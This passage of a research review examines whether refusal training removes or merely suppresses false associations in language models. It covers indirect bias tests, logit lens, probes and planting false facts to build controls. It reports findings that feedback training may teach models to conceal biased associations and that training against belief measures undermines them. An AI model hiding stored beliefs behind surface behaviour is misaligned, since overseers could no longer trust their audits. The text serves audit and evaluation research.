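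Pretraining included 50 differently worded texts on each of 10,000 of these people. Fine-tuning then taught the models to answer questions, using 30 examples for each of 5,000 people. The refusal examples had the same form but asked about people the model had never seen, with "I don't know" as the answer. In testing, a good model would answer questions about 5,000 known people and refuse questions about 5,000 unknown people, whose names came from the same distribution.

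As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about people absent from their training data and recalled fewer facts about people in it. This held for models from about 100 million to 1 billion parameters, but that is only a tenfold range, and it stops well below the size of the models most people use.

According to an appendix, recall fell because the models answered "I don't know" to questions about known people, and almost never because they gave wrong answers. Strong surname links therefore led the models to refuse questions about known people and to answer questions about unknown ones. This is likely because a model needs to learn less about each individual when the surname predicts most of the profile, which makes known people harder to distinguish from unknown ones.

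In another experiment in the appendix, Wang and colleagues added the six attributes to the refusal examples one at a time, keeping refusals at 12% of the fine-tuning data, and tested each attribute separately. Refusal didn't carry over to attributes the examples left out. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" about strangers' birth cities would still answer questions about their employers. Covering more attributes left fewer examples for each, so refusal on the first attribute was weaker when all six were included than when it was alone.

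That result held even at ρ = 0, where there were no surname links to interfere. It suggests that these small models learned to refuse a type of question about strangers rather than to recognise strangers in general. Larger models with broader pretraining might do better. Still, an auditor should ask about several attributes of the same subject before concluding that a model has learned not to guess about it.

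### Evidence from larger models, and a theoretical argument

To see whether real models behave similarly, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B each SimpleQA question ten times and took the most common answer. As a stand-in for ρ, they divided the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the question's entities and the answer's by the number that mention either. The higher this ratio, the more often the models repeated the same answer and the more confidence they stated. In the two models whose internals the team could examine, hallucinations became harder to detect as the ratio rose, and in the group with the highest ratios most detection methods were barely better than chance.

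When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the correct American Academy of Arts and Sciences. By the Wikipedia measure, "computer scientist" was about eight times as closely tied to the wrong society as to the right one. The error seems to come more from her profession than from anything the model had learned about her. Blocking attention only from her name might therefore miss the error, even though it clearly comes from a learned association.

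This part of the study shows that these larger models make the same kind of confident error, but not how they would respond to refusal training, because the team didn't try it on them.

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect confident errors. In their simplified problem, a model predicts whether each point on a sphere is labelled +1 or −1, and the size of the prediction serves as the model's confidence. In some regions one label occurs 99% of the time, and elsewhere both are equally likely. The average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in a region where +1 is common, and −0.98 where −1 is common. Wang and colleagues prove that, as the training data grows, a broad class of models that generalise well will output values close to these averages throughout such regions, including at the 1% of points with the less common label.

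The model will also be confident about points it has never seen. Any confidence cut-off below 0.98 will let these predictions through, even though one in a hundred is wrong and the model has no specific knowledge of any of them. A model could avoid this by memorising every training point and giving zero everywhere else, but it would have learned nothing general. In the experiment, a model that has learned what surnames usually imply will likewise be confident about people it has never seen.

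The proof concerns a type of regression and extends to neural networks only in the idealised limit of extreme width. It also covers confidence cut-offs rather than refusal training, which could rely on other cues, such as whether the full name is familiar. The proof makes the experimental results less surprising, but it doesn't show that refusal training has to fail.

### What these experiments leave open

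Both experiments show that refusal training often fails to trigger on answers that rest on a learned link. If the model still gives its old wrong answer, the false association has obviously survived. (Strictly, a refusal rate records only that the model answered, so a reader can't tell whether the 72% of associated cases that Cheang and colleagues' first copy did not refuse brought the same wrong answers as before.)

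Neither experiment shows which associations the model retains when it does refuse. Suppression is the more likely explanation for the 56 associated cases that the first copy refused, because the test questions were about people who didn't appear in the refusal examples, so the training data contained nothing to single out the false link in any of those cases. But fine-tuning might also have weakened the model's recall of facts about people in general. The refusal of correct answers at almost the same rate fits either explanation. Forcing the model to answer could help to distinguish them, because general damage should make it worse at the correct answers too.

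Refusal training could have weakened the association between each of the 1,000 questions in the training set and the model's old answer, because each example trained the model directly against that answer. Cheang and colleagues report no results for these questions. An audit should test trained and new questions separately, since removal is at least conceivable for trained questions but hard to explain for new ones.

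Wang and colleagues' setup could be used to test directly whether a model still stores the surname links after it learns to refuse. Their model with ρ = 0 can serve as the control, since it had the same training without those links. The test would force a high-ρ model to answer questions about the strangers it refuses to discuss, then count how often its answers match the ones linked to their surnames. A rate well above the control's would show that the model kept the links despite refusing.

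In this setup, though, removing the surname rule might not be desirable, because it is a true generalisation about the invented population and would be useful for making educated guesses. The model's mistake is to state such a guess as a fact about a particular person. Refusing to answer or adding "probably" would correct that mistake and leave the rule in place.

### When there is nothing to remove

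The distinction between removal and suppression may not apply to unassociated hallucinations. If a model has learned no link between a person and a wrong birthday, there is no false association to remove. The model produces a birthday because it was asked for one, and would do much the same for anyone equally obscure. On this view, learning to refuse may fix these hallucinations completely.

The best support comes from *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), which argues that fine-tuning teaches a model a default response for questions beyond its knowledge. When the model can't connect a training question to its answer, it can still reduce its error by learning which answers are common among such questions. This "blind guess" doesn't depend on the question, and the model falls back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

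To test this, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. One version of the training data spread the answers to unfamiliar questions evenly over A, B, C and D, and another split them evenly between B and C. As test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached the distribution of answers it had been trained on for unfamiliar questions.

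In one experiment, two models were fine-tuned on TriviaQA data that differed only in the labels on unfamiliar questions. The model trained on the true answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar, while the model trained on "I don't know" gave that response more often. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were assigned without regard to familiarity, and its responses didn't vary with familiarity. So the refusals must be paired with unfamiliar questions for the model to learn when to refuse.

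Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave models 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among four options scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. The models' default response to unfamiliar questions depended on the penalty for refusing. They guessed when it was 3 points and declined to answer when it was zero.

A pure guess meets the never-learned control's standard for removal even before refusal training, because the original model gives that particular wrong answer no more often than the control does. Counting such cases as successful removals after training would be misleading. The habit of guessing can still come back, and it may produce a different wrong birthday each time. For these questions, an auditor should test how durable the refusal is rather than whether the model remembers a wrong answer.

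This argument has limits, because Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity on TriviaQA by sampling twelve answers and counting the wrong ones. A strong false association could produce twelve wrong answers and so count as completely unfamiliar. Their results describe the typical unfamiliar question, and some unfamiliar questions may produce associated hallucinations. The same caution applies to the 82% that Cheang and colleagues report, since their unassociated group probably includes some weaker associations.

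Refusal also does not fully fix hallucinations where the model has the right answer but fails to produce it, as in the cases Simhi and colleagues describe. It would be better for the model to give that answer.

A model can also memorise its own wrong guesses. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) studied models during reinforcement learning that rewarded some of their wrong answers. The models memorised those answers and still recalled them at about the same rate after further training. They also became less likely to choose "None of the above" on a multiple-choice version of the question. A common safeguard, a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, didn't prevent this.

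An answer that began as a guess in the pretrained model may therefore have become a false association by the time refusal fine-tuning starts. The auditor should sort errors using the version of the model from just before refusal fine-tuning, and sort them again if reinforcement learning follows.

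## Testing for hidden associations with indirect questions

A refusal-tuned model declines most reliably when a question resembles the ones it learned to refuse. An auditor can therefore ask a question that looks quite different, but whose answer would change if the model still had the false association. Unlike a forced-answer test, this indirect test leaves the model able to refuse but is designed to avoid triggering a refusal.

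Researchers have three main designs for this:

- **Word association.** The model attaches one of two labels to each word in a list. If the labels are the names of two tennis players and the words include "Brooklyn" and "Broadway", a leftover link between Blaine Willenborg and New York should affect the pairings.
- **Decisions from hints.** The model makes a choice about people whose relevant trait appears only indirectly, for example through their dialect or a habit.
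- **Multi-step questions.** The false fact is an unstated step on the way to the answer. Asked which river runs along the west side of the city where Willenborg was born, a model that places his birth in New York should name the Hudson.

Most of the evidence on the first two designs comes from models with safety training, and the associations are stereotypes about groups of people.

### Models that pass direct tests of bias

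GPT-4 does well on questions that are easy to recognise as being about bias. On a benchmark of ambiguous questions about social groups, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) then gave it a list of eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words and asked it to write "black" or "white" after each. It wrote "white" after every pleasant word and "black" after every unpleasant one.

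Their score is the sum of the two labels' shares of words that fit the stereotype, minus 1. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. In one test, GPT-4 sorted school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it assigned to "girl" were arts or humanities, and five of the seven it assigned to "boy" were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

Bai and colleagues ran 33,600 such prompts on eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama 2. They tested 21 stereotypes and found significant bias on 19. The test statistic they report implies an average score about 0.4 standard deviations above zero, and the larger models tended to score higher. None of the models refused a word-association prompt, so the design avoided the trained refusal.

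They also tested decisions. In one prompt, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then chose who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. Models refused about 20% of the decision prompts. Judging from the reported statistic, roughly 61% of the remaining choices went against the disadvantaged group, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased model.

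In GPT-4, each extra point of word-association bias multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7. But GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its word pairings may have influenced the decision that followed. Bai and colleagues also tested only models that had been through safety training. Their results show that a model can pass a direct test and still have a biased association, but not whether the training had weakened that association.

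### Dialect, and what human feedback changed

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a before-and-after comparison. The study, published in *Nature* later that year, adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English, and a second set of unpaired tweets. They put each tweet into a prompt that never mentioned race, such as "A person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities the model gave to different adjectives.

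GPT-4's strongest associations included "intelligent" and "ambitious" when the prompt named African Americans, but "suspicious" and "aggressive" when it contained only text in African American English. The team also set up hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a tweet-like statement by the defendant. Overall, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of the standard dialect. When the prompt described the defendant as a murderer, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of the standard dialect.

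To see what training on human feedback does, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had none, with its successor GPT-3.5. They scored each model's strongest associations from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The small change in the second row is not statistically significant, but the samples were small, so this alone is weak evidence that nothing changed. The reported averages and spreads give a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 0.55 for that change, and even the upper end is less than half of the 1.27-point rise in the first row. The feedback-trained model's associations with the name of the group had therefore changed much more than its associations with the dialect.

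Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback training teaches models to conceal their racism. The results fit that conclusion, but GPT-3.5 may have differed from GPT-3 in more than feedback training. Feedback training could also reinforce the prejudice directly. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score a model's responses during such training, often score text in African American English lower than other text.

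### Results on newer models

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. They rated the standard versions as more articulate by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and the gaps on most other traits were smaller. The bias generally grew when a model rated both versions side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, it grew by about half on average.

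In the newer study, naming the dialect in the prompt did not reliably reduce the bias, and in side-by-side ratings it increased the bias for two of the three models. This goes against the earlier study, though the two may not conflict directly, because naming a dialect is not the same as naming a race. The result still counts against assuming that safety training always suppresses the open form of a prejudice.

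Kondapally and colleagues also tried to train the bias away. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard English version when rating that version alone. The gap shrank for half of the twelve traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but grew for eight of them when it rated tweets side by side. An auditor of refusal training should likewise worry that training on one form of a question may do little for another.

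The closest parallel to refusal training is Vedula, Anghan and colleagues' *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a benchmark where the right answer to an ambiguous question is "Unknown". One item describes an old man and a younger one talking, and asks which of them has trouble remembering things. The indirect version calls them Person A and Person B and describes one as having wrinkles and the other as having smooth skin. Volunteers confirmed that each such cue suggests the intended group.

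These are the averages for the eight models whose parameters are public:

| | Group named | Group only hinted at |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "Unknown" | 87% | 27% |
| Bias score (0 = none, 1 = maximum) | 0.05 | 0.31 |

When the team replaced the cues with irrelevant details, such as a blue pen, the models answered "Unknown" at least 93% of the time, so the format of the prompt can't explain the drop.

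The bias score multiplies how far a model's answers lean towards the stereotype by the share of questions it answers. Dividing by that share gives a lean of about 0.4 in both columns, so around 70% of the answers fitted the stereotype whether the prompt named the group or only hinted at it. This is a rough estimate from rounded averages over several topics, but it suggests that naming the group affected how often the models answered much more than which answer they favoured. Raising the refusal logit alone would produce the same pattern.

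Three commercial models did better. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered "Unknown" 68% of the time when the prompt only hinted at the group, and its bias score was 0.10. GPT-5-mini answered "Unknown" 42% of the time, but its bias score was 0.09 because its other answers leaned only slightly towards the stereotype. Counting only how often GPT-5-mini failed to answer "Unknown" would have overestimated its stereotyping.

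### Whether the test measures the right association

An indirect test can detect an association that the training never targeted. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. The model's agreement with openly racist statements fell from 49.6% to 8.1%, but the rate at which it paired "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4% (50% would be unbiased). The training seems to have made the hidden bias worse.

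But when the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the rate in the post-trained model was 38.5%. When they stated that "black" and "white" were colours, the rate was 93.6%, almost the same as in the original test. The model had apparently treated the two words as colours, and the colour black has many negative associations unrelated to people. Sun and colleagues argue that the model's safeguards failed to activate because it had not recognised the topic as race. They count a pairing as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial, which is a reasonable standard for a product, but the pairing is ambiguous as evidence of a hidden belief. The strongest result in Bai and colleagues' study is open to the same doubt because it used the same two words, and they also found less bias with names.

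Factual hallucinations raise the same problem. A word-association test can't separate Obama's true link to Chicago from the false one about his birthplace.

### True patterns in the text

A model may also score as biased because it has learned something accurate. Memory trouble becomes more common with age, so it is reasonable to guess that the person with wrinkles is the forgetful one, even though nothing in the story supports it.

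The problem is clearer in Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues' *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026). Straattaal is an urban variety of Dutch with many words from Sranan (a language of Suriname), Moroccan languages and Papiamento. The team asked models to pair Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents with names typical of people with or without a migration background. On Bai and colleagues' scale, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Qwen3-30B scored 0.05. Because many Straattaal words come from languages spoken by migrants, a high score could reflect knowledge of the language as well as prejudice.

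Oldenhof and colleagues then gave a version of the test to 40 Dutch speakers, who averaged 0.84. In 100 of the 160 tests, participants assigned every word to the stereotypical name. The researchers suspect that people noticed the two kinds of word and sorted them deliberately. If so, the test, though indirect, doesn't measure an automatic or hidden association in people. The association wasn't well hidden in the models either, since most of them also linked Straattaal to migrants when the researchers asked for a direct rating.

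### Wording, and reasoning before the answer

Small changes to the procedure can change the results substantially. In the Dutch study, naming the language varieties and social groups raised the models' scores by 0.36 on average. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT identified the bias in its own word pairings when the researcher followed up on them, whereas GPT-4 had largely failed to identify such bias when Bai and colleagues asked it to check its answers.

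Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the word-association test with and without reasoning, the intermediate text some models write before answering. They used fifteen of the stereotypes on which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
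| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI row compares two different models, but the Claude row compares one model with a setting on and off. The Claude model's score fell by more than two-thirds with no change to its parameters, so whatever stored associations produced the higher score were still there. Suppression can therefore also produce a low score on an indirect test.

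Apsel and Jones also tested associations that no developer has a reason to discourage, such as the tendency of "cause" to appear near bad things and "restore" near good ones. Reasoning did not significantly change these. One possible explanation they offer is that models apply values from their training to stereotypes when they reason, though they can't confirm this from the outputs alone. An auditor should run indirect tests with reasoning off where possible, and again with it on, because users will often have it on.

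### Questions that need the false fact as a step

Multi-step questions work better than word lists for testing for factual hallucinations because they can depend on one particular relation. The answer to the river question depends on where Willenborg was born, so a general link between his name and New York is less likely to produce it.

A question can hide either the subject or the answer. *GONE* (2026), a study of unlearning, uses a language model to write questions that take about two steps to answer. The short answer is exactly the target fact, which the question doesn't name. "In which city was the 44th US president born?" hides Obama's name, but it still asks for a birthplace and may trigger the refusal. Asking which lake borders his birthplace hides the city as well. A model that still places his birth in Chicago should answer Lake Michigan.

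The main factual evidence comes from *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), which tried to recover facts from models after applying several unlearning methods meant to erase them. For five of the methods, multi-step questions recovered more facts than single-step ones in most of the models tested. The paper infers that unlearning mainly blocks direct access to a fact and has little effect on its deeper connections. That is plausible, but multi-step questions can also be easier to guess, so the comparison with a never-learned control matters. The models had also gone through unlearning rather than refusal training, so the recovery rates don't carry over to refusal-trained models.

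A failure to recover the fact is harder to interpret. The model may not store which river borders New York, or it may store both facts and fail to combine them. The auditor can check the first possibility by asking about the river alone, and the second by asking the same multi-step question of the model from before refusal training. If that earlier model answers "New York" when asked where Willenborg was born but doesn't answer "the Hudson" to the multi-step question, the multi-step question can't detect the false association and should be dropped.

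### From stereotypes to false facts

The stereotype studies show that training can change a model's direct answers far more than its answers to indirect questions, but not how often refusal training has this effect when the model has learned a factual error. There are reasons to expect that rate to differ from the rate for stereotypes.

A model learns a stereotype from a huge number of sentences, and the stereotype can affect its judgements about jobs, character, guilt and much else, so many different indirect questions can reveal it. A false birthplace affects very few other answers, so many indirect questions will fail to reveal it even if the association is intact. Safety training also teaches a model to avoid a whole category of statement, which it can recognise from a word such as "Muslim", whereas knowledge refusal depends on signs that the model lacks an answer. Those signs may persist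 when the question is asked indirectly. If they do, the model could refuse the river question too, and the auditor would learn nothing about what it has stored.

Stereotype tests also have a natural baseline, because an unbiased model should treat the two groups alike. A test for an association between Willenborg and New York has no such baseline, so the auditor needs a control in which that association was never learned.

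An experimenter could plant the falsehood in one model and keep another without it as a control. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes an established way to plant a false fact, which is to fine-tune a model on synthetic documents that present it as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examines how deeply models come to believe facts planted this way. Both models would then get the same refusal training and the same indirect questions.

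The indirect questions must stay out of the training data. Sutradhar and Roger found that training against one of their measures of belief made such measures harder to trust. Similarly, if a developer adds the river question to the refusal examples, the model may learn to refuse it, and the auditor can no longer use that question as a test.

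## Looking for the false answer in the model's internal states

All the tests so far depend on what the model writes. An auditor who has the model's parameters can also measure how strongly the model favours the old wrong answer over other candidate answers, even if it no longer writes any of them. The auditor can do this with the probabilities of the candidate answers, the predictions implied by intermediate layers, or probes.

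### Scoring answers the model doesn't give

Even an answer that the model almost never gives has a probability, so the auditor can supply one and check how probable the model finds it:

1. Put the question in the model's usual prompt format.
2. Append a candidate answer, such as "New York", as if the model had written it.
3. Run the model once over the whole text and record the probability of each token in the answer, given everything before it.
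4. Multiply those probabilities together.

If "New" has a probability of 0.02 and "York" has a probability of 0.9 after "New", the score for "New York" is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. Longer answers tend to score lower because their scores are products of more numbers below 1, so a common variant takes the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens in the answer.

After refusal training, the model assigns most of the probability to the opening words of a refusal, so every city scores low. The useful comparison is therefore between New York and other cities in the same model.

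A second method is to show the model the question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is correct, with "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. The score is the probability of "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B", which excludes refusals. This score measures how likely the model is to label an answer correct, which can differ from how likely it is to produce that answer.

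The first method can mislead when an answer can be written in several ways. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The first token "Saint" had a probability of 0.24, "St" had 0.12 and "C" (for an alternative name) had 0.13. Their total of 0.49 was higher than the 0.31 for "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, but the model picked "Mos" because it was the most probable single token. For each candidate answer, including the old wrong one, the auditor should add up the probabilities of all its usual forms.

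### Reading the intermediate layers

At each word position, a model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer updates. After the last layer, a matrix called the output head converts the list into logits. With the logit lens, the auditor takes the list after an earlier layer, say layer 20 of 32, rescales it as the model would before applying the output head, and passes it through the output head. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers.

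To look for a hidden answer, the auditor uses the model's internal state at the last position of the prompt to rank the candidates at every layer. Suppose "New", the first word of "New York", ranks above the other cities from layer 20 to layer 26, and then the first word of a refusal overtakes it. If the original model shows the same early lead and a never-learned control doesn't, refusal training has probably left the recall of New York in place and changed what happens afterwards.

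The lens is easy to misread, though. Earlier layers may hold the answer in a form the output head can't convert, and then the lens shows nothing useful. It also shows only the next token, so "New" could be the start of New Orleans.

### Training a probe

The auditor fits a probe to the layer being examined, so the probe can detect information that the output head would miss. Auditors usually probe the last position of the prompt, before the model has written its first word, so that the wording of a refusal can't affect the reading.

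1. Collect several hundred similar questions, such as the birthplaces of other tennis players. Leave out the questions under audit.
2. Run the model on each question and save the activations at the last position, for every layer.
3. Label each question with what the probe should predict.
4. Fit a linear classifier for each layer on most of the questions, and use a separate batch to choose the best layer.
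5. Apply that classifier to the questions under audit.

Many published probes predict whether the model's answer will be right. Such a probe could show that the model is likely to be wrong about Blaine Willenborg without showing that it favours New York. It may miss even the likely error, since probes of this kind are poor at detecting associated hallucinations. For an audit, a better label to train the probe on is the city that the original model named, right or wrong.

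The probe should be simple. *Grounding Probes* (2026) points out that a linear probe recovers only what the activations already encode linearly, whereas a probe with several layers can compute the target itself. If a powerful probe infers from an American-sounding name that New York is a likely guess, we learn little about the model.

### Answers that 1,000 samples never produced

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to test whether models hold more facts than they express. For each fact, they pair every right answer with every plausible wrong one. They define the model's knowledge, K, as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher, averaged over different wordings of the question. A K of 1 counts as perfect knowledge. The answers can be scored internally, from the model's activations, or externally, from its output probabilities. When K is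 higher by the internal score than by any external score, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions. Each question asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author, because these answers are hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the correct one if it hadn't appeared. Another language model graded the answers. To save computing time, they used only one wording of each question.

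The external scores were the two versions of the answer's probability and the score from the correct-or-incorrect method. The internal score came from a linear probe that read the activations after the model processed the question and a candidate answer. The probe's training set used 2,000 questions that the model got right, pairing each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. Taking right answers from familiar questions and wrong answers from unfamiliar ones might have taught the probe to recognise familiar questions instead of right answers.

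The internal score gave a higher K than every external score for all twelve combinations of model and question type. It exceeded the best external score by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best external score was always the correct-or-incorrect one.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma gave these scores to the six candidate answers:

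| Answer | Output probability | Correct-or-incorrect score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe correctly ranked all eight pairs formed from the two right answers and four wrong ones, but it gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465 of being correct. K measures ranking, so a perfect score doesn't mean the activations strongly favour the right answer.

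For 56% of questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. This figure falls to 7.2% if the right answer must also have an output probability below 1%. An audit can therefore miss an answer that a probe of the activations ranks highest, even with very heavy sampling.

Such cases are still a minority. The probe ranked the right answer first in only 32% of questions, even though that answer was always on the list. Part of the 40% gap may also come from training, because the probe, unlike the external scores, was trained on labelled examples. A probe can learn shortcuts from the answers themselves, such as ranking full company names higher. An auditor can check for this by keeping the candidate answers and changing the subject of the question. If the probe still ranks "New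 York" above the other answers for players the model never linked to the city, it is not detecting anything about Willenborg.

### Turning the score round

Gekhman and colleagues looked for correct answers that models encode but don't output. To look for a false association, an auditor can count how many plausible alternatives the old wrong answer still outranks. The candidates should include popular guesses, because any model would rank New York above an obscure village, and the auditor must use the same list for every model.

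Here are invented output probabilities for Willenborg's birthplace. The never-learned control has had the same refusal training as the tuned model.

| | Original model | Refusal-tuned model | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (old wrong answer) | 60% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Los Angeles | 6% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Chicago | 4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Miami (right answer) | 3% | 0.15% | 0.2% |
| Boston | 2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
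| Alternatives outranked by New York | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| New York divided by the other four | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Tuning cut the probability of New York by a factor of fifty, so the model would almost never say it. But New York still outranks every alternative. The ranking alone is weak evidence, because New York also outranks three of the four alternatives in the control, a model that never learned the link.

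The last row is more informative. New York's ratio to the other cities was ten times the control's before tuning and four times afterwards, so tuning weakened the preference but did not remove it. A real audit would average the comparison over many questions, because a single ratio could be high by chance.

The auditor can make the same comparison with probe scores, but the probe would have to be trained differently from the one in *Inside-Out*. That probe was trained only on questions the model got right, so the right answer was always the model's preferred answer, and the probe could have learned to recognise either. If it learned to recognise right answers, it might give New York a low score even in a model that still favours it. Adding questions that the original model got wrong, with its usual answer labelled as the positive example, would separate the model's preferred answer from the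 right one.

### Comparing base and instruction-tuned models

Comparing base models, which have only been pretrained, with versions tuned to follow instructions gives some evidence of where tuning acts. Yeom and colleagues compared 18 such Qwen and Llama models, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. They call a hallucination a "commitment failure" if the model assigned at least 20% of its first-token probability to forms of the right answer. Commitment failures made up 16% of hallucinations in the smallest tuned models and 47% in the 70-billion-parameter tuned Llama.

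Most of these cases are weak evidence of hidden knowledge. In about 80% of them, the model's first token matched the right answer and the rest went wrong, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". Many names start with "Adam", so a high probability for that token is poor evidence that the model favoured Adam Smith. The remaining cases, where the first token was already wrong, made up only 3% to 10% of the tuned models' hallucinations.

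In those clearer cases, the wrong token's average probability rose with size in the tuned models, from about 0.3 to 0.57 for Qwen and 0.49 for Llama. In the base versions of the smallest and largest models, it was about 0.3. Tuning seems to make large models commit more firmly to one answer, right or wrong. It didn't create commitment failures, since they were about as common in the two largest base models (42% and 40% of hallucinations) as in their tuned versions (41% and 47%).

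Yeom and colleagues also compared how well one can detect errors from a model's outputs and from its activations. They gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions to four sizes of Qwen3.5. The output score was the probability of the correct option, and the internal score came from a probe on the last layer's activations before the model produced its first word. They evaluated both scores by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

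The output score ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 for the base models and from 0.97 to almost 1 for the tuned ones, an average gain of 0.29. The reported gain for the probe was only 0.08. Yeom and colleagues conclude that tuning partly changes the internal representations but greatly changes how the model turns them into output. If so, refusal training could also change the model's outputs much more than the information it stores.

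The comparison between the two scores is weaker than it looks. The output score uses the answer key, while the probe has to predict an error without it. A tuned model also usually picks the most probable option, so the probability of the correct option almost determines whether it answers correctly. Base models often start with something other than an answer. On short-answer questions, the 2-billion-parameter base model gave line breaks a probability of 93% to 98%. If it did the same on multiple-choice questions, its output score would be low mostly because it delayed its answer.

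The probe's gain also depends on the layer. It averages about 0.12 in the middle layers. In the appendix's last-layer scores, it averages about 0.02, and the largest base model scores slightly higher than its tuned version. Both averages are well below 0.29, so the broad pattern holds, but the exact difference isn't a reliable measure of where tuning acts. The models had also gone through general instruction tuning, not refusal training alone, and the probe detected errors in general rather than a particular false answer.

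### Controls for a probe

A probe can score highly using the question alone. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, give the example of a model that is good at science and bad at history. A probe could predict most of its errors by recognising the subject, without detecting whether the model knows any particular answer. The type of question can also be a clue, because a random guess is right half the time when there are two options.

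Their remedy is to estimate how well a predictor does from the question alone and subtract that from the probe's score. If a probe is right 85% of the time and a classifier given only the words of the question is right 80% of the time, the activations have added about 5 points. The subtraction is approximate because the two kinds of information can overlap. The difference can also be very small. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), a correctness probe on Qwen3-1.7B added at most about 3 points.

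A different problem is that a probe can score well by chance or because of a flaw in the procedure. To check for this, the auditor randomly reassigns the labels to the questions and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Any success with the shuffled labels must come from one of these two sources. With 100 test questions and two equally common labels, random guessing gets 50% on average, but the best of 32 layers could reach about 60% if their errors were independent. A probe trained on the real labels that scores 62% is therefore barely above what chance could produce. Choosing the layer on one set of questions and testing on another avoids most of this inflation.

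Fitting a probe before refusal training and applying it unchanged afterwards tests whether the information has stayed in the same form. The probe can't have learned anything from the tuned model, so if it still works, that is good evidence that the form hasn't changed. Du and colleagues did this with general post-training, using probes that separate true statements from false ones. On the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, probes fitted to the base version scored within 4 percentage points of probes fitted to the tuned version, and were sometimes slightly better. This shows that a general distinction between true and false survived post-training, but not that a specific false answer, such as a wrong birthplace, would survive.

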